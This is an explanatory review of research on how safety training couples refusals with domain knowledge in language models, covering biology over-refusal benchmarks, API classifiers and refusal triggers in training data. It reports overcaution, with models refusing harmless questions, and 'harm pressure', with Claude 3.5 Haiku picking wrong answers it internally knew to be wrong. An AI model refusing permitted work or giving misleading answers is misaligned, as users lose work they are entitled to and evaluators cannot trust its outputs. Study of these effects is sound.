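# Coupling between safety refusals and domain capabilities in fine-tuned language models

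## What refusals and domain capabilities are, and how they can be coupled

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons and break-ins, but this training can also make some models refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. A domain capability is what a model knows and can do in one subject, such as virology, network security or arithmetic. Refusals and domain capabilities are coupled when changing one also changes the other. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous biology requests might make it worse at ordinary biology, and fine-tuning a model on medical text might make it refuse less. How this coupling arises, and whether developers can remove it without damaging something else, depends on where the model represents refusals and knowledge.

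In September 2026 Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research how saponin works. Saponin is a soap-like plant compound that bursts human cells, and laboratories use it to remove a patient's DNA from a sample before sequencing the microbes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 wrote a report that Quick graded at 75%. All four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) also answered, and two of them scored 85%. Bede Constantinides, who wrote up the comparison in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) on bede.im, had earlier seen an Opus model refuse to explain what a k-mer (a stretch of DNA k letters long) is, in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

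The refusal reveals very little about Opus 5.5's knowledge of saponin. It would be surprising if the newer model had lost what the older one knew, but an answer from a different model is only weak evidence. The refusal also may not have come from the model, since Constantinides attributes it to Anthropic's classifier, a separate program that screens conversations.

This problem affects most measurements of hosted models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts, five times each. A third of the prompts are harmless, such as a request to design a molecule that binds EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs target. Kimi K2.6 refused these harmless prompts 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 refused them 76.6% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B never refused them. Across the full benchmark, 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's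 models cited safety policy. That looks like a filter with a few stock replies, so Weidener and colleagues treat the result as a property of the access path, meaning everything between the user and the weights.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts written by experts. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, so heavy over-refusal is limited to a few models. In a second run of four models some weeks later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts, up from 45.5%, and almost all of the refusals now came from the API, the interface through which customers reach the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November 2026. The model is very unlikely to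 have learned that much biology in a few days. A filter shares no parameters with the model behind it, so it cannot damage what the model knows. Refusals trained into the weights are the harder cases.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text. It learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and acquires most of its knowledge in the process. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions or decline them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer documents after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning come next, and are together called post-training.

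In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the responses in example conversations. Some of those responses are refusals, though often not many. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe as far as preference training, used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. Of these, 10,957 (about half a percent) came from CoCoNot, a safety dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and about 220,000 came from three synthetic mathematics datasets.

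Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. The Olmo 3 recipe uses 150,000 pairs, of which 2,203 come from CoCoNot. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 built their pairs. They sampled candidate responses from 20 outside models and from their own partly trained model. GPT-4o then scored each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average became the "chosen" one, and the developers drew the "rejected" one from the rest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to favour the chosen response. GPT-4o did not score harmlessness, so refusals were judged only on the other four qualities.

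Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a reward as one computed by a simple deterministic function, usually as right or wrong, instead of being judged by another model. A function that checks mathematics answers does not assess refusals, but training on its rewards still changes the weights that produce refusals.

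Models seem to learn to refuse during supervised fine-tuning. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares the released checkpoints (copies saved at successive points in training) of one OLMo model. The base checkpoint almost never refuses harmful prompts, while the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and all later ones refuse nearly all of those selected for the test.

Safety data can also affect a model earlier, during pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment with two branches of one model. In the last part of pretraining, one branch saw web text and the other saw safety text. Both then went through the same supervised and preference training. The safety branch ended up slightly less capable, and this loss dates from pretraining, the only stage where the branches differed.

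### Concepts as directions

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process a text token by token. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + feedforward(h)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Since layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

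Suppose the stream held only two numbers, so that each prompt could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. If prompts about viruses lie towards the right and prompts about cooking towards the left, an arrow pointing right is a "virus" direction. If prompts the model is about to refuse lie near the top and prompts it will answer lie near the bottom, an arrow pointing up is a refusal direction. The dot product of a point h with a concept's arrow, which has length one, measures how strongly h expresses that concept. Because the two arrows are at right angles, moving a point up makes refusal more likely without changing how strongly the point expresses the virus concept.

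If the refusal arrow instead stands at 60 degrees to the virus arrow, each unit of "virus" in a prompt adds half a unit of "refuse", because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A harmless virology question then starts out partway to a refusal merely because it is about virology. Erasing everything that lies along the refusal arrow also removes a quarter of the virus reading (0.5 squared). This overlap is the simplest geometric form of coupling. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many nearly perpendicular arrows, so lack of space does not force the two arrows to overlap. To investigate whether training makes them overlap anyway, researchers compare the stream on prompts a model refuses with the stream on prompts it answers.

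### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a set of parallel ones, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. A small network, the router, does the choosing. The layer's output is

y = Σ g_e(x) E_e(x), summed over the chosen experts e

where x is the input vector for the token, E_e(x) is what expert e computes from it, and g_e(x) is the weight that the router gives that expert.

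Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router picks two of them. For some token, it gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. It keeps A and B and turns their scores into weights that add up to one, here using softmax, which gives e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. The output is 0.73 E_A(x) + 0.27 E_B(x), and C and D do not run. This saves a lot of computation. Weidener and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters but uses 12 billion at a time.

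Changes in routing can also stop a model from using knowledge it still stores. If B and C had scored almost the same, a slight change to the router during safety training could have made it select C instead of B. B's parameters would be unchanged, but the knowledge stored in them would not be used for this token. Despite the name, an expert does not necessarily specialise in a subject.

### Withheld, damaged in training, or damaged by an edit

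People use "coupling" for three situations that call for different remedies. In the first, called withheld knowledge, the model has the knowledge but doesn't show it, because it refuses or deliberately answers wrongly. In the second, safety training has altered parameters that the model needed for the subject, so the knowledge is degraded or gone. This loss is the domain-specific part of the alignment tax, the general name for capability lost through safety training. In the third, the safety-trained model still had the knowledge until someone changed selected parameters directly, without ordinary retraining, to adjust its refusals. Such a weight edit can have off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour, including lost domain knowledge.

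A refusal rate does not measure a model's domain knowledge or its ability to apply that knowledge. Marshall and colleagues separate refusal evaluations from knowledge benchmarks, which are often multiple-choice, and from tests of applied skill, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

The easiest way to test whether a model is withholding knowledge or lacks it is to rephrase the question. If a model declines a question about a virus's life cycle but answers it in a textbook phrasing, it was withholding the answer. Weidener and colleagues tried something similar on five models and 36 prompts, changing only the system prompt. The refusal rates of the non-Anthropic models shifted by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points. The weights stayed the same, so lost knowledge can't explain any of that shift. Failure under every phrasing is ambiguous,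 though, because the model may have lost the fact, never known it, or learned to withhold it very thoroughly.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most refusals because the model only has to pick a letter. Interpreting the score requires comparing it with the base model's score on the same questions and with the score expected from guessing, which is 25% for four-option questions. A drop from the base model's score suggests that training damaged the capability, but a model can also pick wrong answers on purpose. An unchanged score doesn't rule out damage, because recognising the right answer in a list is easier than producing it.

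The most informative test compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after an intervention. Suppose a base model gets 70 of 100 virology questions right. After safety training, it gets 45 right, refuses 30 and gets 25 wrong. An edit then stops the refusals, and the model gets 60 right. For simplicity, assume that the questions it gets right after safety training and after the edit are all among the original 70.

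- Of the 45 questions that the safety-trained model had answered correctly, the edited model still gets 42. The edit broke 3.
- It also gets 18 right that the safety-trained model had refused or missed. Those were withheld, provided that the intervention itself taught no virology. (An edit that contains no virology cannot do so. Retraining on new text can.)
- That leaves 7 questions which the base model could answer and the edited model cannot. Either safety training or the edit destroyed this knowledge, and these scores cannot show which, because the safety-trained model never gave a correct answer to compare with.

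Giving the safety-trained model a multiple-choice test before the edit would settle most of those 7. A study that reports only the last two stages, which is all it can do without access to the base model, cannot measure the damage from training.

### A thin layer, or shared parameters

On one view of post-training, pretraining builds a model's capabilities, and safety training adds a shallow habit of refusing that leaves them intact. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) presents an early mechanistic version of this view, based on models trained on synthetic tasks. Fine-tuning these models rarely altered the underlying capability. It mostly added a small transformation, called a "wrapper", and a few more training steps on a relevant task restored the hidden capability.

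In the better-known version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) rightly object that none of those terms is defined, and they propose a measurable substitute. Let C(T_δ | θ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T when it has access to the weights θ. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, this length is small when θ is a pretrained model. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and on some of these tasks they found programs of at most 151 kilobytes that got strong performance out of models. But getting the best results from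 models that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training reduced that length by orders of magnitude. So the ability was present in the base model, but reaching it took a long program. None of the three tasks involves refusing, so the result supports only the part of the thin-layer view that concerns capabilities.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined both factual knowledge and refusal. The study gave models pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence with Seattle, copied pieces of the residual stream from the true case into the false one, and recorded where this flipped the model's verdict to "true". In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps of where facts are stored correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base model and the final post-trained one. The truthfulness direction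 was also much the same in both models, but the refusal direction differed. Representations from the base model worked in the post-trained model, while copying in the opposite direction often failed, so post-training had also added something new. The study is probably the best single piece of evidence for the thin-layer view, but it concerns simple facts, and a fact can stay in the same place and still become harder for the model to use.

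Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of a chat model's behaviour a shallow change to its base model can reproduce. They froze a Llama 2 base model except for its last linear layer, which turns the final vector into a choice of token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe responses fell from 0.66 to zero, matching the chat model. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Across two model sizes, the shallow change recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics. Refusing therefore requires a much smaller change to the model than arithmetic does. Ordinary safety training can change every layer, however, so its effects may not be limited to such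 a shallow change.

The opposing view is that refusal and knowledge use the same parameters, so changing one also changes the other. Some indirect support comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), who found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning keeps improving as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. If post-training changes a model enough to improve its reasoning, it can presumably also harm that reasoning.

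Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety can be separated from other capabilities in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment and picked out the directions in which it was largest. If these directions were specific to safety, filtering them out of a later update that included harmful training should remove harm with little loss of other capabilities. They fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but mathematics accuracy also fell, and faster than when they removed random directions. The directions they had picked out were ones in which the model is sensitive to any training. The experiment rules out a neat linear separation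 of this kind, but not a sparser or nonlinear one.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. In one model pair, tested on three benchmarks of 30 harmful prompts each, copying the feed-forward weights carried over 19, 17 and 27 refusals, while copying the attention weights carried over 5, 2 and 10. The model with the copied feed-forward weights also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. A second pair showed no such over-refusal, but it was tested on only five harmless prompts. Earlier work had located much of a model's factual knowledge in feed-forward layers too, which makes it plausible that refusals and knowledge share parameters, though they could also use different parameters in the same layers.

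*SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the circuit behind refusals, the set of components that produces them, during safety training of Llama-3-8B. The circuit changed gradually, and several alternative circuits could each produce refusals. These circuits shared some components, which may also support basic language ability. The paper hypothesizes that this could explain the alignment tax, because updates aimed at refusals would also change parameters used for other tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly treats the thin-layer account as unsettled in general, though it may hold for particular models and interventions.

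The two views may partly describe different parts of refusal. As *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, models can encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and one recent study splits refusal itself into recognition and execution. The thin-layer view seems right about execution, since a model needs no knowledge of biology to produce a stock apology. Recognising whether a question about a virus is dangerous or just homework does require that knowledge, and it is hard to see how a model could do it well using parameters that hold none.

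## Refusals that look like missing knowledge

Multiple-choice tests avoid most refusals, but safety training can lower multiple-choice scores too. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) studied this effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. When a user stated a harmful purpose before asking a question, the model often picked the wrong answer instead of refusing. The researchers call this "harm pressure".

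One experiment paired each of 129 two-choice questions with a statement of harmful intent. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so an evaluator who saw only the second score would probably conclude that Haiku knew nothing about the subject.

The base model still scored 100%, so post-training is responsible in some way. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it created the mechanism behind the wrong answers or extended one already present in the base model to a new setting.

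### How harm pressure works

To find out whether Haiku still represented the right answers, the researchers looked at its features. A feature is a direction in activation space that is active on one recognisable kind of text, and one of Haiku's is active on correct answers. If the harmful statement had changed what the model represented as true, this feature should have become stronger on the wrong option. It was weaker than usual, but on 93% of the questions (about 120) it was still stronger on the right option. Haiku answered only 62 questions correctly, so on at least 58 it represented the right answer but gave the wrong one.

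The fault turned out to be in attention. An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and it mostly copies information from the tokens with the highest scores. Queries and keys are roughly sums of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ a_i b_j (q_i · k_j), summed over all pairs i, j

Here a_i is the strength of feature i at the current token, b_j is the strength of feature j at the earlier token, and q_i · k_j depends on the head's weights. A pair of features increases attention to the earlier token if its product is positive and decreases it if the product is negative.

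When Haiku answers an ordinary multiple-choice question, certain attention heads pick out the correct option. In these heads, a query feature that means roughly "an answer is needed here" pairs positively with the "correct answer" feature. Under harm pressure this pairing continues, but a second one competes with it. A feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" becomes active at the current token. In ordinary conversations, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It pairs negatively with features that respond to harmful phrases. In one of these heads, the product for this negative pairing was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs.

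An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a wrong answer. Suppose the correct option normally scores 3 and the wrong one scores 1. After softmax, the head gives them 88% and 12% of its attention. A harmful statement activates the refusal feature, which takes 2.5 off the correct option, because it contains the harmful phrase, and 0.3 off the wrong one. The scores are now 0.5 and 0.7, so the wrong option gets 55% of the attention and the head copies the wrong letter forward.

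Suppressing the refusal feature should remove both deductions, and in the experiment it raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. The intervention added no facts about the questions, so the refusal feature had been masking knowledge the model already had. Making the wrong option look more harmful should also help, because the deduction then applies to that option too, and doing so raised accuracy to 81%.

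Making the correct option look less harmful should have had the same effect, but it did not work consistently. Perhaps the model combines signs of harm from many layers and features, so suppressing one leaves the others active. The researchers also found that the refusal feature interacts with activity their features don't capture. The two-feature account is therefore incomplete, although the 93% result is strong evidence that the refusal feature causes most of the errors.

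Haiku scored close to chance, which fits interference between two signals better than a deliberate strategy of withholding answers. A model that systematically avoided the correct option would score close to zero. The refusal feature also had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. It responded to what looked harmful, and the harmful option was usually the correct one.

 

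These findings come from one small, older model and 129 questions, and Anthropic's interpretability team presents such updates as preliminary. But Goel and colleagues found hints of a wider pattern. When users list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, Haiku typically refers them to a doctor and pays little attention to the symptoms, at least partly because of similar interactions. An evaluator could easily mistake this for poor medical knowledge.

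### Measuring over-refusal in biology

Few evaluators can inspect a model's features, so most count refusals. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its specific capabilities. In a specialist field, a useful evaluation also needs harmless prompts that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

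BioTIER, the biology benchmark from the nonprofit SecureBio, sorts its 542 prompts into three tiers:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio wants models to refuse these for general users.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** (149 prompts) covers work such as general virus engineering, which SecureBio would open to verified researchers only.
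- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times per model. If the API reported a refusal or a filtered response, they counted that run as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller language models voted on whether the response contained the substance of what the user requested.

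This grading rule can fail to separate refusal from ignorance. A response that offers only generic or related information counts as a refusal, so a model that knows nothing more specific could look cautious. The graders do not check accuracy, so a confident but false answer counts as compliance. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of refusal policy and an upper limit on access to information.

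The table combines their results from April to July 2026 with SecureBio's later runs. "Hazardous" covers the first two tiers.

| Model | Run | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7 | early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
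| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–July 2026 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April–July 2026 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 52.3% | about 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | April–July 2026 | 47.1% | about 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | April–July 2026 | 5.6% | about 98–100% |

Models that refuse a larger share of hazardous prompts also tend to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, but Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused came from the 10 themes, out of 24 in the harmless tier, that are close to hazardous topics. A virologist would therefore be refused much more often than average, and an ecologist probably less often.

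Much of the difference between models seems to come from how readily they refuse in general. Marshall and colleagues analyzed which prompts each model refused and found that overall refusal frequency accounted for 61% of the variation. The next largest pattern, which separated practical requests from conceptual ones, accounted for 10%. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well.

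*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found something similar beyond biology. It analyzed 192 models and eight safety benchmarks using a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the traits of test-takers and the properties of questions together. "Refusal strictness", truthfulness and contextual harm were the three factors that explained most of the variation between models. A high refusal rate in biology may therefore reflect a model's general strictness more than how its training treated biology.

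### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The index combines five tests into one score, a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything would still lose points for the harmless ones.

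Four of the five tests build on public benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. *FORTRESS* (2025), one of the public benchmarks, tests whether safeguards on national security topics hold up against adversarial users without making the model less useful. OR-Bench, another, contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound sensitive. In a released sample of results, Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a simple grading method that searches each response for refusal phrases. That method would miss harm pressure because a wrong answer contains no refusal phrase.

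Two models can also get similar combined scores while behaving very differently. If refusals of harmful prompts had two thirds of the weight (an invented figure), Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 85 on the November BioTIER results and Grok 4.7 about 86, although Opus refused more than two fifths of the harmless prompts and Grok refused almost none. Anyone interested in over-refusal needs separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

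The index is also a limited guide to specialist work. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, which is where researchers in virology or network security tend to meet refusals. The launch article's distinction between API refusals and model refusals is more useful.

### When a separate classifier refuses

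An API refusal typically comes from a classifier outside the model, while a model refusal is text that the model generates. The two look the same in a table of refusal rates, but only a model refusal can be evidence that safety training has linked refusal to a subject in the model's weights.

Claude Fable 5 shows how large the resulting error can be. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, classifiers screened prompts about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI engineering before they reached the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That average covers every kind of user, but the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

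Vals AI also ran GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted each blocked question as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The first score includes correct answers from Opus 4.8 to about 38% of the questions, and the second marks Fable 5 wrong on questions it never received, so neither measures Fable 5's own scientific knowledge.

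A substitute model can make the problem harder to notice, because the user gets an answer instead of a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged prompts in Fable 5's place, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Someone who ignored the logs could easily mistake the lower figure for a weakness in science. Even with the logs, the two rates are hard to compare, because the tasks that don't trigger the classifier are not a random sample.

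The clearest comparison tests the same weights with and without safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, except that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. For the previous version, 5.1, Anthropic published both models' scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks involved no cybersecurity. Because the two models share the same weights, a loss of knowledge cannot explain the gap.

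Developers can also adjust a classifier at any time without retraining the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The BioTIER runs showed similar changes. SecureBio traced both Claude Opus 5.5's jump on the harmless prompts and Grok 4.7's decline on the hazardous ones to the number of API-level blocks. A hosted model's refusal rate should therefore be reported with its test date, and results for two models tested in different months may not be comparable.

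The saponin comparison from September is a small example. Opus 5.5's refusal came with a notice that the model's "safeguards flagged this session", which suggests that a classifier caused it. But bede.im reports only one prompt, and grades vary a lot even within one model: DeepSeek V4 Pro got 60% at one effort setting and 85% at a higher one. The comparison shows what this kind of refusal looks like to a biologist, but it can't be used to rank the models' knowledge.

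An API refusal does not show, however, that the weights are free of coupling, because a classifier that blocks a prompt also hides what the model would have done with it. Before Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on BioTIER shifted to the API, they all came from the model itself, which declined nearly half of the hazardous prompts. The model may still refuse the same prompts when no classifier blocks them first.

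Open-weight models avoid this difficulty because evaluators can run them without any classifier. Artificial Analysis does this for its index, but it tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints. The index therefore compares bare models with models plus any filters their developers have added. If an open-weight model refuses a harmless question when it runs alone, the refusal comes from its weights, and the cause is probably in its training data.

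## How training examples tie refusal to a subject

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse to help with fraud. One training example pairs a refusal with a request for a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The request has a harmful aim (deceiving buyers), a subject (making a video to promote a product) and some ordinary wording ("Can you help me"). Only the aim justifies the refusal, but the model learns to refuse the prompt as a whole. It may then also refuse harmless requests about promotional videos, or even harmless requests that begin politely. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, calls such harmless cues "refusal triggers".

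### Why the loss does not single out the aim

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one example is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the target response y given the prompt x. When y is a refusal, anything in the prompt that makes refusing more likely lowers the loss.

A toy model gives each cue in a prompt a weight and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum of the weights. All weights start at zero. The model is trained to refuse a harmful prompt that contains three cues: theft, filing cabinets and the phrase "explain the steps". The gradient is the same for all three, so their weights rise together. Once each weight reaches 1, the model refuses the harmful prompt 95% of the time and a harmless question that contains only the last two cues 88% of the time.

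Developers usually add harmless prompts with helpful answers to prevent this. Xue and colleagues write the combined objective as

L = α Σ l(x_h, y_r) + (1 − α) Σ l(x_b, y_a)

The first sum runs over harmful prompts x_h with refusals y_r, and the second over harmless prompts x_b with helpful answers y_a. The function l is the loss for one example, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the refusals.

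The formula doesn't specify which harmless prompts to use, and in the toy model the choice matters a lot. Training on a request for a poem about Paris doesn't change the filing-cabinet weight, because the prompt doesn't mention filing cabinets. Training on a harmless question about filing cabinets lowers that weight, so the theft weight must rise for the model to keep refusing the harmful prompt. With theft at 6 and the other two cues at −1.5 each, the model still refuses the harmful prompt 95% of the time but the harmless one only 5% of the time.

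Real models seem to take similar shortcuts, though without such a tidy list of cues. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *EVOREFUSE* that Llama 3.1 8B refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, but answered when they changed these words to "bold" and "burst". Across their test prompts, words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" contributed most to refusals.

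Harmful examples can also push a model towards refusing a harmless lookalike that has the correct, helpful answer in the training data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, derive the effect for a single training step. Let m be the log-probability of refusing the lookalike minus the log-probability of answering it. A small step on the harmful examples changes m by approximately

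Δm ≈ η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

where η is the learning rate and g_harm is the combined gradient of the harmful examples. The other two are the gradients the lookalike would produce with a refusal or a helpful answer as its target. If g_harm has a dot product of 0.6 with g_refuse and 0.2 with g_help, a step with η = 0.1 raises m by 0.04, and the model becomes a little more likely to refuse.

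In Llama 2 7B Chat, the gradients of harmful examples did align better with g_refuse than with g_help. They also closely resembled one another, so they added up over many examples, while the gradients of harmless examples were more scattered. The derivation covers only the push from the harmful examples. The lookalike's own helpful answer pushes the other way, and the final result depends on which push is stronger. Chen and colleagues therefore strip from the lookalike's gradient whatever lies along the main harmful directions, which improved over-refusal results by up to 14% relative to the second-best method. (A later section covers the geometry behind this.)

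### The filing-cabinet test

To check whether models learn triggers in practice, Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part from each harmful training prompt and tested what remained. One original prompt was a question about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each prompt and wrote a version that kept only those. The researchers then gave each version back to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if GPT-4o did not answer helpfully.

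GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels, each further from the original than the last. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused each version after supervised fine-tuning.

| Version | Filing-cabinet example | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How to open a filing cabinet and take out documents, legally and securely | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | The same request in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
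| Level 2 | The same request without "legally" | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | How to obtain documents safely in an office | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The α = 0.2 column is better evidence than the α = 1 column, where the helpful examples have no weight and the model may simply have learned to refuse almost everything. At α = 0.2, refusals have only a fifth of the weight, yet the model still refused 71% of the triggers, and the rate fell as the wording moved away from the training prompts. Level 1, which changes the words but keeps the people, objects and actions, barely lowered the rate. The model therefore seems to have associated refusal with the content of these requests, not only with particular words.

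A Llama 2 model showed a similar decline, from 66.9% to 31.7% at α = 0.2. But before this training, it had refused 22.2% of the triggers and only 3.2% of the level 3 versions, so some of the decline is because the vaguer prompts sound more innocent.

The model's hidden states (its internal vectors) fit the same account. Xue and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the triggers and those of ordinary user requests from Koala, a collection of dialogues, averaging from the 15th layer onwards. The requests that the trained Llama 2 model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs. This is a correlation from a model trained at α = 1, so it supports the trigger account but does not prove that closeness causes the refusals.

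### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

If triggers cause over-refusal, helpful examples should reduce it most when they contain the triggers. Xue and colleagues tested this by keeping the harmful examples the same and changing the helpful ones. One set of helpful examples had about 22,000 from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, and the other had 248 made from the triggers. They started with a variant of Llama 3 8B that had already been altered to refuse very little, so the experiment shows what happens when training restores refusals.

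GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and the SQL tasks involve database queries. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests that mirror its harmful ones, while Sorry-Bench contains only harmful requests.

| Training | GSM8K refused | SQL refused | Harmless JailbreakBench refused | Harmful Sorry-Bench answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.8% | 10% | 85.7% |
| Supervised, generic data | 95.75% | 99.1% | 96% | 1.4% |
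| Supervised, matched data | 0.99% | 5.4% | 56% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, generic data | 0% | 2.1% | 67% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched data | 0% | 1.3% | 18% | 25.3% |

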